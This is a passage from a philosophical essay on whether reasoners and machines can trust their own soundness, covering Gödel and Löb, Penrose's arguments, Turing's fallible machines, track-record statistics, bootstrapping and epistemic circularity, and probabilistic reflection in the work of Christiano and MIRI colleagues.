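Line 11, ⊢ Bel(G), is the first line that fails. The guesser has ¬Bel(⊥) only as a guess, so it gets G only as a guess. Condition 1 applies only to sentences that the reasoner asserts with complete certainty, so ⊢ Bel(G) does not follow, and neither does the contradiction in line 12. G is true, because it means "I am not certain of G" and the guesser is not certain of G.

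The experiment with the two lights works the same way. Suppose the "no" light flashes only if the subject is certain that the answer is no. A subject who is 99.9 percent confident that the light won't flash is not certain, so it doesn't flash, and he is right. But if the experimenter resets the probe to detect any belief held with more than 99 percent confidence, the light flashes and the subject is wrong. His guess was safe in the first case because the question concerned certainty. Questions about the guesses themselves can bring the paradox back, and they require a theory of probability.

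### What happens when the machine promotes its guess

A programmer impressed by the machine's confidence might make Con(F) an axiom. This is always possible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any sentence that F does not prove is trivially provable in a system that has it as an axiom. The machine now uses the extended system, F₁, and can prove G(F). But its guess was only about F. To trust its new proofs, it has to make another guess, about F₁, just as each level in the tower of theories needs a new axiom.

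Confidence that F is consistent doesn't by itself justify equal confidence that F₁ is. F₁ contains F, so the machine should be no more confident of Con(F₁) than of Con(F). It might reasonably be much less confident, because F₁ can be inconsistent even when F is consistent, as happens when F is PA plus "PA is inconsistent". But a machine that is 99.5 percent confident that F is sound should be at least as confident that F₁ is sound.

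Promoting Con(F) from a guess to an axiom adds no evidence for it, but it also changes how the machine can respond if someone finds a contradiction in F. A machine that only guessed Con(F) can drop the guess and look for the faulty axiom, while a machine that treats Con(F) as an axiom has no rule for giving it up.

A program could automatically adopt as an axiom any guess that reaches 99.9 percent confidence. Let U be the system that includes all the axioms this rule adds. If the program became 99.9 percent confident of Con(U), the rule would make Con(U) an axiom of U, and U would be inconsistent. The same thing happens to McCullough's mathematician when he formalizes his own leaps of trust. The program can avoid this only if its confidence in Con(U) stays below 99.9 percent or its designer exempts Con(U) from the rule.

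### Turing's fallible machines

Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, defended machines that make mistakes. While describing the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed, to the London Mathematical Society, he considered an objection from logic. For some formal systems, no machine can correctly sort all formulas into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually reach a decision.

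Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could occasionally give a wrong answer where it would otherwise give no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and we tend to overlook this and give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems imply nothing about how much intelligence can be shown by a machine that doesn't claim to be infallible.

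Allowing a machine to make mistakes does not remove the limit entirely. A machine that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many formulas. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and get a machine that was never wrong, which is impossible. So Turing's machine can be reliable on some classes of questions, but nobody can perfect it by correcting its mistakes one at a time.

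Turing (1950) returned to the objection in the paper that introduced the Turing test. For each machine, there is some question about a closely related machine that it will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing admitted that this makes us feel superior, but pointed out that we often give wrong answers ourselves and can triumph in this way over only one machine at a time.

He also distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which the machine works as designed but produces a false sentence. We must expect a machine that draws conclusions from experience to make errors of conclusion occasionally. A machine's guess about its own reliability is a conclusion from experience, so it may guess wrongly that it is consistent even when it works as designed.

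### Gödel's theorem-proving machine

Gödel was interested in a machine that makes no mistakes, although nobody can prove that it makes none. In his December 1951 lecture, *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg describes the mind's superiority as central to the lecture and notes that Gödel had claimed as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians.

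Gödel could not rule out what he called a "theorem-proving machine". Penrose describes a version, T, that lists exactly the true Π1 sentences whose truth human mathematicians could in principle perceive. Someone might discover T empirically, but nobody could perceive with certainty that it was sound.

People who found T could still guess that it was sound, perhaps after comparing its output with known theorems for many years. They could then guess that G(T) is true. T does not list G(T), so by the definition of T no mathematician could ever prove it. G(T) would be an absolutely unsolvable problem only in that sense, since people could still have good reasons for believing it.

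Penrose accepts that T is logically possible but considers it far-fetched. T would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond standard set theory, and such questions made no difference to the survival of our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection favored a general capacity for understanding instead. This is a reason to doubt that evolution produced a specialized algorithm for advanced mathematics, but it counts against T only if the general capacity is not computational, which is what Penrose wants to prove.

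Chalmers explains why such empirical discoveries need not lead to a contradiction. A reasoner with F's internal resources could learn from outside, for example through perception, that F is consistent, and infer that G(F) is true. A contradiction would arise only if F could reach this knowledge "wholly under its own steam".

Whether information comes from outside F depends on what F describes. McCullough notes that F might represent a mathematician's inherent reasoning ability, a snapshot of his brain that includes what he has learned, or the limit of everything he could ever know. Suppose a trusted colleague tells the mathematician that F is consistent. If F is his inherent ability, this information comes from outside F and causes no trouble. If F is a snapshot, accepting the information makes him a different system. If F is the limit of everything he could ever know, he can't learn anything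 from outside it, but he can still guess that F is consistent.

### Do mathematicians only guess that their methods are sound?

*Shadows of the Mind* includes an imaginary dialogue in which a robot mathematician marks some of its assertions as unassailable. The robot's creator uses Gödel's argument to show that it cannot have come from the procedures he says produced it. The robot refuses to give up its belief in its own infallibility and goes mad. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, suggests the robot could have said, "I guess we must very occasionally make mistakes," and added that its claim to be infallible was one of them.

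Penrose replied that this misses the point. He agrees that mathematicians make mistakes, but says these are correctable and that mathematicians can usually recognize them by an ideal standard of proof. He also thinks they do more than guess that this standard is sound. In his view, anyone who believes what a system proves must also believe that the system is sound. If mathematicians can guarantee that its rules are sound, they can also guarantee its Gödel sentence, which can't be derived from those rules.

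McDermott uses a historical example to challenge the idea of unassailable belief. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and its flaw did not become public until 1890. (The theorem is true, and Penrose points out that Kempe's attempt contributed to the 1976 proof.) McDermott asks what would have marked a result as unassailable in the meantime. Publication in a good journal would not have been enough, and some errors have survived in print for more than a century.

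Penrose hoped to filter out the errors. He argued that one could consider a huge collection of possible robots and keep only a finite number of the assertions on which they agree. He thought some computational procedure could then remove the remaining mistakes, unless something like a "conspiracy" prevented every such procedure from doing so.

McDermott imagines giving mathematicians 500 years to answer a question of limited length and another 500 to look for errors in their answer. If no wrong answer ever survives, the method must leave some questions unanswered, by an argument like Gödel's. But people can use that argument to find a missing truth only if they know that no wrong answer survives. McDermott expects that neither a machine nor the mathematical community would ever settle whether this is true. Penrose complained that McDermott had not addressed his actual argument. Even so, people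 could use a method that removes every error without knowing that it does.

McDermott also argues that one can believe a program underlies one's reasoning without believing that its conclusions are true. A program's rules describe how a computer moves from one state to the next, and they can be consistent even if the computer responds to every sentence P by printing "P and not-P". If someone showed McDermott a program listing that supposedly embodied him, he would expect some of its conclusions to be wrong.

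Penrose argued that we could establish that such a system is sound by examining its axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers answers that a program that simulates a brain need not contain anything that looks like an axiom. Logicians can construct an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but its rules may be as hard to assess as the original program.

McCullough treats Penrose's certainty as a fact about psychology, and thinks the argument poses little threat to people with a "more relaxed attitude" toward the possibility that they are unsound. This seems right about human methods as a whole, but not about every part of mathematics. Many mathematicians are certain that PA is consistent because they understand its axioms. But nobody has a list of all the methods people could use, so certainty about PA does not extend to all of them.

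A mathematician who only guesses that all her methods are sound can keep her theorems, but she can't use Penrose's "I am F" argument. She can say that if she is F, then G(F′) is probably true, but the argument needs a proof of G(F′) to reach its contradiction.

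## What can a track record show about a reasoner's reliability?

A track record can show that a reasoner is usually right about questions like those in the record, if something other than the reasoner decided which answers were right. By itself, it can't show that the reasoner never errs or that its beliefs are consistent. Anyone who comes to believe either claim after 10,000 successes is also relying on how probable that claim seemed before the first one.

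### What 10,000 correct answers show

Suppose a machine has answered 10,000 questions, all correctly. To use this record to calculate the probability that the next answer is correct, we need a prior, an assignment of probabilities that we make before seeing the record. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely.

If the success rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is pⁿ. The average of pⁿ over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). Given that the first n answers were right, the probability that the next m will all be right is therefore 1/(n + m + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1), which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

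With n = 10,000 and m = 1, the probability is 10,001/10,002, or about 0.9999. With m = 1,000,000, it is 10,001/1,010,001, or about 0.01. So, given the same record, the next answer is almost certain to be right, but a run of a million right answers is very unlikely.

The uniform prior spreads probability over a continuous range of success rates, so the hypothesis that the machine never errs, which means a rate of exactly 100 percent, has probability zero. No record can raise a probability of zero. For a track record to support this hypothesis, we have to give the hypothesis some probability at the start. The table shows what happens when we do this and spread the remaining probability evenly over the success rates.

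| Prior probability that the machine never errs | The same after 10,000 right answers | Probability that the next million answers are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Under all four priors, the next answer is correct with probability at least 0.9999. In the last three rows, the record multiplies the odds that the machine never errs by 10,001, so those rows differ only because their starting odds differ.

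The problem of the priors is the question of which starting probabilities are reasonable. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, argues that reliabilism can help solve it. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. But if the quality of a prior depends on the reliability of the process behind it, a machine assessing itself has to assess how reliably it chooses priors, which is the kind of question its track record was supposed to answer.

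Statisticians often estimate an upper limit on the error rate without a prior, by asking how high the rate could be before the record became surprising. If a machine erred on 0.1 percent of questions, the chance of no errors in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 3,000 trials without an error put an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without an error, and no number of trials would lower it to zero.

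An error rate of 0.1 percent may be harmless in a quiz but not in a long proof. If a machine makes independent errors at this rate, it will get every step of a 1,000-step proof right only 37 percent of the time. To raise this to 99 percent, it would have to err on only about one step in 100,000, and we would need about 300,000 trials without an error to establish such a low rate. Errors may not be independent, however. A machine that gets every step wrong in one proof out of a thousand, and no steps wrong in the others, also has a 0.1 percent error rate per step, but 99.9 percent of its proofs are perfect.

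### Testing consistency

Consistency is harder to test than a success rate, because a single contradiction makes F inconsistent, even if the shortest proof of that contradiction is longer than any we could search. Suppose we check every proof in F up to some length and find no contradiction. This is evidence that F is consistent, because a consistent system would be certain to pass the test. The evidence is weaker the more likely an inconsistent system would be to pass too.

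Suppose we begin with 50 percent confidence that F is consistent. If an inconsistent system of this kind would have only a 1 percent chance of passing, our confidence should rise to 99 percent, but if it would have a 90 percent chance, only to 53 percent. We have no random sample of inconsistent systems from which to estimate this chance, so the estimate is largely a matter of judgment.

It is easy to construct a system whose fault doesn't appear immediately. The earlier program, which calls a number n prime whenever n divides 2ⁿ − 2, gives 339 right answers in a row when tested on each number in turn from 2. The uniform prior then gives a probability of 340/341 that the next answer is right, but the next number is 341, which the program wrongly calls prime. Similarly, PA becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that every n above 1 that divides 2ⁿ − 2 is prime, but anyone who tested the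 axiom in the same order would see it hold 339 times before it failed.

Mathematicians who are confident that PA is consistent because they understand its axioms have a better reason than the fact that past searches found no contradiction. The calculation above includes this understanding in the prior.

### Frege and Kempe

A track record supports a prediction only if the questions in it resemble the questions to come. In 1893, the logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, in which he tried to derive arithmetic from purely logical axioms. The laws of arithmetic he derived were true. But in 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. Frege's axioms imply that this class exists, and it is a member of itself if and only if it is not, so the axioms are inconsistent.

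Frege's system had been inconsistent all along, so it could also prove the negation of every theorem he had derived. But his proofs about numbers did not involve a class like Russell's, so nine years of success with them were weak evidence that the system as a whole was consistent.

Penrose suggests that mathematicians may have become more cautious since Frege's time. McDermott, who admits to caricaturing this view, takes it to imply that Frege would have avoided his mistake if he had resolved to be less reckless. If mathematicians now use safer methods, Frege's failure should count less against them. But we can leave a failure out of the record only if we could have recognized the work as reckless before anyone found the contradiction. Otherwise we could make any record look perfect by calling each failure atypical once it was discovered.

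The verdicts in a record also have to be right. Kempe's faulty proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood pointed out its flaw in print. During that time, anyone counting the theorems mathematicians had proved would have counted this one as a success. McDermott sees no reason to think any other period is free of such mistakes.

A lack of objections to a proof is evidence of its correctness only if people have looked for errors. It is weaker evidence if those people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose ten people read a faulty proof, and each has an even chance of noticing the flaw. If their chances are independent, all ten will miss it only about one time in a thousand. But if they find the same steps obvious, so that either all of them notice the flaw or none do, all ten will miss it half the time. Penrose's proposal to have a large collection of robots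 vote on mathematical statements has the same weakness. As McDermott explains, it works only if the robots' errors are rare, random and statistically independent.

We also have to decide what to score. Kempe's conclusion was true but his proof was faulty, so we would mark him right only if we scored conclusions and ignored proofs. A machine that reaches right answers by faulty steps may have an excellent record until those steps lead to a wrong answer.

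When a marker misses some errors, the record supports a weaker conclusion. If the marker misses half of them at random, 3,000 answers with no recorded errors put an upper limit of about 0.2 percent on the error rate, instead of 0.1 percent. If the marker misses all of them, the record puts no upper limit on the error rate.

### When a reasoner marks its own answers

A machine that checks its own answers can easily miss every error. Suppose it answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, gets 700 right, and then checks its answers by working through the questions again. If it uses the same deterministic procedure, which always gives the same output for the same input, it will reach the same 1,000 answers and mark them all correct. It will then record a success rate of 100 percent when the real rate is 70 percent.

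The recorded rate would have been 100 percent even if the machine had been right only 7 percent of the time. Because the record would be the same whatever the machine's real success rate, it gives no reason to favor one hypothesis about that rate over another, even if a million answers were marked this way.

A procedure that involves chance is a little better. Suppose the machine has a 70 percent chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly on each attempt. Two independent attempts then agree 58 percent of the time, because both are right 49 percent of the time and both are wrong 9 percent of the time. Someone who knew the machine worked this way could estimate its accuracy from the rate of agreement, except that a machine that was right only 30 percent of the time would agree with itself equally often. And if the machine is always right on 70 percent of the questions and always wrong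 on the rest, its attempts always agree and the check is useless again.

In *Bootstrapping*, the philosopher Stewart Cohen describes the same limitation in a person who tests her own color vision. If things kept changing color as she looked at them, she would have reason to distrust her eyes, so the fact that they don't is some evidence that her vision is reliable. But Cohen considers this evidence too weak to justify that conclusion. If red things always looked green to her, for example, her test would probably not reveal the problem.

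A machine can avoid this limitation on its own if it has a different way of checking. When the program above classifies 341 as prime, a few trial divisions show that 341 is 11 × 31. The check would be informative even if one machine ran both procedures, because a flaw in the first does not cause a matching flaw in the second.

### Alston on circular arguments

It may not always be possible to check a procedure with a different one. We know about the physical world through our senses, so it is hard to see how we could check whether they are reliable without using them. Suppose we list many of our perceptual beliefs, find that nearly all of them were true, and conclude that perception is reliable. To find out whether there was a goldfinch outside the window, we had to look, either out the window or at a photograph.

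*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) gave this problem its name. The argument from the record of perception is epistemically circular because anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on perception in practice. It isn't logically circular, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises, which are only about particular beliefs and whether they were true. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic sources.

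He argues that such arguments can justify their conclusions. Suppose I am justified in believing that there is a tree in front of me whenever it looks that way and I have no good reason to doubt it, even if I don't yet have a justified belief that perception is reliable. I can then collect many justified beliefs of this kind, notice that they were true, and infer that perception is reliable. This inference gives me a reason to trust perception, which I had previously trusted only out of habit.

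Alston argues that the way things look can justify a belief even if we aren't also justified in thinking that looks are a good guide to the truth. If looks weren't enough by themselves, he sees no reason why looks together with a belief in their reliability would be enough. We would need another belief, that this combination is a good guide to the truth, then another about the new combination, and so on without end. We have to stop somewhere, and he sees no reason not to stop with the way things look.

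Alston admits that an epistemically circular argument can't convince someone who really doubts its conclusion, because that person won't accept the premises. It also can't provide what he calls "full reflective justification", in which we justify a belief, all the premises we used to justify it, all the premises behind those, and so on. Eventually we would have to use the conclusion we were trying to establish. But he thinks no belief has this kind of justification, so its absence is not a special problem for beliefs about reliability.

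He was less comfortable with circular arguments in later work. In a 1993 book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he points out that the same argument can be made for crystal-ball gazing. If crystal balls are reliable, we can use their record to show that they are. Yet when we ask which sources are reliable, we want to separate the good ones from the bad. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) quotes a still later passage in which he says that circular arguments will not do this.

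Two machines that mark their own answers could both have perfect records and conclude that they are reliable, even if one is right 99.9 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. If Alston's original argument applies to them, the first machine may be justified in its conclusion, but the second is not, because its procedure is unreliable. Neither machine can tell from its record which of the two it is.

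### The gas gauge

In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose car has a reliable gas gauge, though she has no evidence either way about its reliability. One day she sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right this time. She does the same on many other days, whatever the gauge reads. Eventually she notes that it has been right every time and concludes that it is reliable. Vogel argued that something must be wrong with any theory that allows such conclusions.

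This is absurd, since she has never checked the gauge against anything else. Yet every step seems justified under reliabilism. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. The remaining steps are ordinary deduction and then induction. Vogel called her procedure "bootstrapping" and concluded that reliabilism is false.

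*The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes Cohen's principle, from a 2002 paper, that a source can give people knowledge only if they know it is reliable. Cohen extended Vogel's objection to cover every theory that rejects this principle. If a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable, we can use that knowledge to show that it is reliable, which makes knowledge about reliability too easy to get.

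But the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that Cohen's principle rules out bootstrapping only if we strengthen it to require that we know a source is reliable before we learn anything from it. To know this, we would need knowledge from another source, whose reliability we would also have to know first, and so on. Since we have only finitely many sources, we would end up going in a circle and never know anything. Ancient skeptics used a similar argument, known as the problem of the criterion.

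### Tests that cannot fail

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, identifies a different fault in Roxanne's procedure, which is that it can't count against the gauge. She doesn't know what the gauge will read tomorrow, but she does know that she will decide that it is right. Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation". Suppose someone plans to investigate a claim p between now and some definite later time. The investigation is no-lose if it meets three conditions:

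1. She is not justified in believing p now.
2. She knows now that she will not be justified in believing not-p at the later time.
3. She knows now that if p is true, she will be justified in believing p at the later time.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification should not allow any such investigation, except in a few special cases such as memory loss. In his example, a king has heard a rumor that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumor is true and convincing inventions if it is false. The jester's stories happen to be true, but hearing them gives the king no more justification for believing the rumor than he had before. A theory on which he is now justified would imply that he had a reason to attend a performance whose general content he already knew.

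A machine that checks its own answers by repeating the same procedure is in a similar position. Let p be the claim that it is right at least 95 percent of the time. The machine has no evidence for p yet, and it knows that the check will produce no evidence against p. If reliabilism is true and the machine knows this, it knows that the check will justify it in believing p if p is true, so the check is a no-lose investigation.

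By contrast, a search for contradictions in F could find one. Titelbaum's test therefore doesn't exclude such a search as evidence that F is consistent, though the evidence may be weak.

Vogel himself wondered whether a test that can't fail is always defective. Whenever I check whether I am conscious, the answer is yes, but this doesn't make the answer doubtful. Titelbaum replies that this case does not meet the first condition, because whenever I can carry out the check, I have justification for believing that I am conscious. But a machine that doesn't yet know its own reliability lacks justification, before it checks, for believing that it is reliable.

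Other philosophers think a theory can avoid Roxanne's conclusion without giving up much. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a few modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to block the objection to reliabilism, and that a complete ban would be unwarranted. Peter Markie, in *Easy knowledge*, allows that a source can give us knowledge before we know it is reliable, and questions whether Cohen's bootstrapping case is possible.

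Titelbaum describes several ways to avoid no-lose investigations without accepting skepticism, each with a drawback. One is to deny that we are always justified in believing what follows from our justified beliefs. Roxanne might then be justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not in believing that the reading matches the tank. Another, proposed by Crispin Wright, is that we are entitled from the start to trust a few fundamental sources such as perception. This entitlement has to be limited, since the king isn't entitled to trust the jester he is investigating. Critics also object that Wright shows only that we can't conduct any inquiry without trusting these sources, not that we have reason to think they are reliable.

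A third way is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. Roxanne could then notice after her investigation that she was not justified in trusting the gauge. Since she knows that she would be justified if the gauge were reliable, she could infer that it isn't, so the investigation could count against the gauge. This doesn't seem to help a machine whose only method of checking is the one that produced its errors, because it would have no way to notice that it lacked justification.

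### Does every source have to vouch for itself?

The strongest defense of a machine that checks itself is that people are in the same position. They can't show that perception is reliable without using perception, or that reasoning is reliable without reasoning. James Van Cleve argues that any theory strict enough to forbid bootstrapping leads to skepticism. Unless we accept that nobody knows anything, perhaps we have to let the machine trust itself too.

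The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to prove that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he was honest. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) shows that asking can sometimes be useful. Suppose half the inhabitants of a version of Smullyan's island are knights and the other half are fools, who answer at random. Asked whether they are knights, all of the knights and half of the fools will say yes. A person who says yes therefore has a 2/3 chance of being a knight, up from 1/2. His answer is some evidence because he could have said no, unlike Roxanne's repeated readings of the gauge.

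Now suppose there are equally many knaves, who always answer incorrectly and so also say that they are knights. After a "yes", the chance that we are talking to a knight rises from 1/3 to 2/5, but so does the chance that we are talking to a knave. We should therefore still expect the person to be right half of the time. Similarly, the machine that agreed with itself 58 percent of the time could have been right 70 percent or 30 percent of the time.

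According to Barnett, Roxanne's mistake is trusting the gauge on the first day. She has no reason to think it is reliable, so she isn't justified in believing that the tank is full, or in believing anything she infers from that. If this is correct, using a doubtful source to evaluate itself is no worse than using it for anything else, because we shouldn't be using it at all.

This would lead to skepticism if it also applied to our own minds, but Barnett thinks we should treat them differently. He suggests that we can be justified in using our own perception and reasoning before we have evidence that they are reliable, even though we can't be justified in trusting a gauge or a stranger without such evidence. We could then legitimately use our faculties to check themselves. Reid would disagree, since he gave our faculties and external sources the same status.

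It isn't obvious how to apply this distinction to a machine, because all of its procedures are in some sense internal. But the machine can't consider any evidence without some of them, such as the ones it uses to read its record, count the successes, and draw a conclusion. If it had to prove that these were reliable before using them, it could never begin, and the same is true of people. Its answers to the questions in the record are more like the readings of Roxanne's gauge. The machine should compare those answers with something else where it can, even though everyone has to trust some basic sources.

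The machine has even less justification for trusting its own record if it has a specific reason to doubt its answers. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, following Michael Bergmann, points out that a person who suspects her color vision is faulty can't remove the suspicion by relying on her color vision. Likewise, if an outside examiner finds that a machine is right only 70 percent of the time, a perfect record compiled by the machine itself doesn't rebut that finding.

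### When a machine can trust its record

A machine can justifiably infer from its record that it is reliable if the questions in the record are a fair sample of those it expects to face, and if the procedure that marks its answers would have caught its errors. It should infer only that its success rate on such questions is high, not that it never errs. Suppose someone picks 3,000 problems at random from the kind the machine usually solves, the machine writes a formal proof for each, and a separate program accepts all of the proofs. The machine can then reasonably guess that fewer than about one in a thousand of its proofs of this kind contain a mistake.

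This guess assumes that the program that checked the proofs is reliable, that the record is accurate, and that future problems will resemble past ones. The machine can test some of these assumptions, for example by running a second proof checker or comparing its record with a copy someone else kept. But each test relies on some other source, so the machine can't test all its sources without relying on some of them. As Alston says of people, we can show that some sources of belief are reliable only by relying on others. A student who judges her ability by her marks, for example, relies on her teachers' judgment.

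The machine's guess that it is consistent is less well supported, because an examiner can check its proofs but has no known answer to compare with its guess about Con(F). Even after 3,000 correct proofs, the machine's confidence in its own consistency would depend mostly on how plausible it found its axioms to begin with.

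## Do the paradoxes return when self-trust is a matter of probability?

A reasoner that is certain of its own soundness contradicts itself, but one that is only confident of it might not. In *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked what would happen to an agent that is 99 percent confident of its own correctness.

Christiano's example is a machine that consults a deduction engine before each decision, and could save energy by replacing the engine with a generator of random answers. Suppose the engine deduces that opening box A will earn the machine a nickel and that opening box B will kill it. The engine is useful for this choice if box A is better whenever the engine deduces that it is. But by Löb's theorem, the engine can prove this only if it also proves that box A is better. A commenter replied that the machine doesn't need such a proof, because it can deduce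 that random answers would make its later choices random. Christiano thought the machine would still need the statement that Löb's theorem rules out, and that the only way around this was to weaken the statement by inserting "probably".

He used calibration to make the question more precise. Take a sentence A, a time T and a probability p. Let S1 be "at time T, I give A probability p", and let S2 be "at time T, I give A probability p, and A is true". The machine believes that it is calibrated about A if, for every p, the probability it gives S2 is p times the probability it gives S1. For example, if it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will give A a probability of 0.8, it should think there is an 8 percent chance that it will do so and that A is true.

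When p is 1, this means the machine is certain that if it is certain of A at time T, then A is true. Christiano thought that the reasoning behind Löb's theorem would then make the machine certain of A, whatever statement A is. He therefore suggested letting the probability of S2 be anywhere between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01 times that of S1. He did not know whether this weaker condition also leads to contradictions, or whether it would give the machine enough reason to keep its engine.

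### Belief above a threshold

Suppose a reasoner counts as believing a sentence if it gives the sentence a probability of at least 0.99. If it gives 0.99 to both A and "A implies C", it may give C a probability of only 0.98 and so not believe C. If a conclusion depends on 51 premises, each with probability 0.99, the conclusion's probability may be as low as 0.49.

In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the reasoner believes of each ticket that it will lose, and is certain that one will win. These 101 beliefs cannot all be true, but there is nothing wrong with the reasoner's probabilities.

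To derive a contradiction from certainty, Chalmers assumes that a reasoner believes whatever follows from two of its beliefs. A threshold reasoner does not meet this condition, so the derivation does not carry over as it stands.

However, this offers less protection than it seems to. A conclusion can be less probable than each of its premises only when the reasoner combines several uncertain premises. If A has probability 0.99 and the reasoner is certain that A implies C, then C has a probability of at least 0.99. A self-referential sentence can cause trouble even when the reasoner uses only inferences of this kind.

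### "I give this sentence less than one half"

Let P(A) be the probability that the reasoner gives A. Gödel's construction produces a sentence H for which PA proves

H ↔ P(H) < 1/2.

A reasoner that is certain of PA's theorems must therefore give H the same probability as the sentence "P(H) < 1/2". Now suppose that it also has exact knowledge of its own probabilities:

1. If P(H) is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain that it is. It is then certain of H, so P(H) is 1.
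2. If P(H) is 1/2 or more, the reasoner is certain of that. It is then certain that H is false, so P(H) is 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such reasoner can exist.

Making the reasoner less confident about its own probabilities does not remove the paradox. Suppose it is only 51 percent confident of the right answer to "Is P(H) below 1/2?" If P(H) is below 1/2, the reasoner gives "P(H) < 1/2" a probability of 0.51, so P(H) is 0.51, which is a contradiction. If P(H) is 1/2 or more, it gives "P(H) < 1/2" a probability of 0.49, so P(H) is 0.49, which is also a contradiction.

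Christiano's tolerance of 0.01 does not help either if the reasoner knows P(H) exactly. When p is the actual value of P(H), S1 then has probability 1, and S2 has probability 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. In both cases, the probability of S2 differs from p by more than 0.01. To avoid the contradiction, the reasoner has to know its probabilities less precisely.

### Reflection with open intervals

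In 2013 Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out a way to do this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an announcement of the result, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the four developed it. Their reasoner satisfies the following reflection formula for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

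If a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(A) < b) = 1.

If the reasoner gives A a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.699 and 0.701. But the formula never makes the reasoner certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

This removes the contradiction from H. If P(H) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that it was, and P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that, and P(H) would be 0. So P(H) is exactly 1/2. For each open interval around 1/2 with rational endpoints, the reasoner is certain that P(H) lies in it, but it assigns probability 1/2 to P(H) being below 1/2. If the formula allowed closed intervals, we could set both a and b to 1/2. The reasoner would then be certain that P(H) is exactly 1/2 and therefore that H is false, and the contradiction would return.

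The formula also implies less about self-confirming sentences than Löb's theorem does. In PA, a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. The probabilistic counterpart is a sentence K equivalent to "P(K) > 1/2". By the same reasoning as for H, the formula restricts P(K) to 0, 1/2 or 1, but does not require the reasoner to believe K. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to analyze such sentences by proving a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

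MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in a theorem by Alfred Tarski, who proved that a consistent language able to describe its own sentences cannot define which of them are true. If it could, it could also express "this sentence is not true". A reasoner that obeys the reflection formula can talk about its own probabilities in its own language, and those probabilities behave much like degrees of truth.

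Christiano and his colleagues proved that for any consistent theory of the right kind, some coherent assignment of probabilities gives every theorem probability 1 and satisfies the formula. For each assignment P, they considered the set of assignments that are certain of every true statement placing one of P's probabilities in an open interval. They then used a fixed-point theorem to show that some P belongs to its own set.

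The proof gives no method for calculating P, and no program can calculate it if the theory contains PA. If a program could compute P to any desired precision, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time, always adding either the sentence or its negation. At least one of the two must have positive probability together with our earlier choices, and we would add whichever one the program first showed to have it. The result would be a consistent theory containing PA that proves or disproves every sentence of arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem rules this out.

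The reasoner also cannot be certain that it satisfies the reflection formula, follows the rules of probability and gives every theorem probability 1. If it were, it could repeat the argument above and become certain that P(H) is exactly 1/2. It would then conclude that H is false, so P(H) would be 0 rather than 1/2.

The reasoner's trust in its own probabilities also breaks down at sharp boundaries. It assigns a 50 percent probability to P(H) being between 0.4 and 0.5. Given that P(H) is in this range, H is certainly true, but calibration would require H to have a probability between 0.4 and 0.5.

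*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* bases a different approach on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which paradoxical sentences need not be true or false. It uses the word "true" to state the principle that a reasoner knows its own probabilities. If it is true that the reasoner gives A a particular probability, the reasoner is certain that this is true. The principle therefore requires nothing when there is no truth about what the reasoner's probability is.

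### Logical induction

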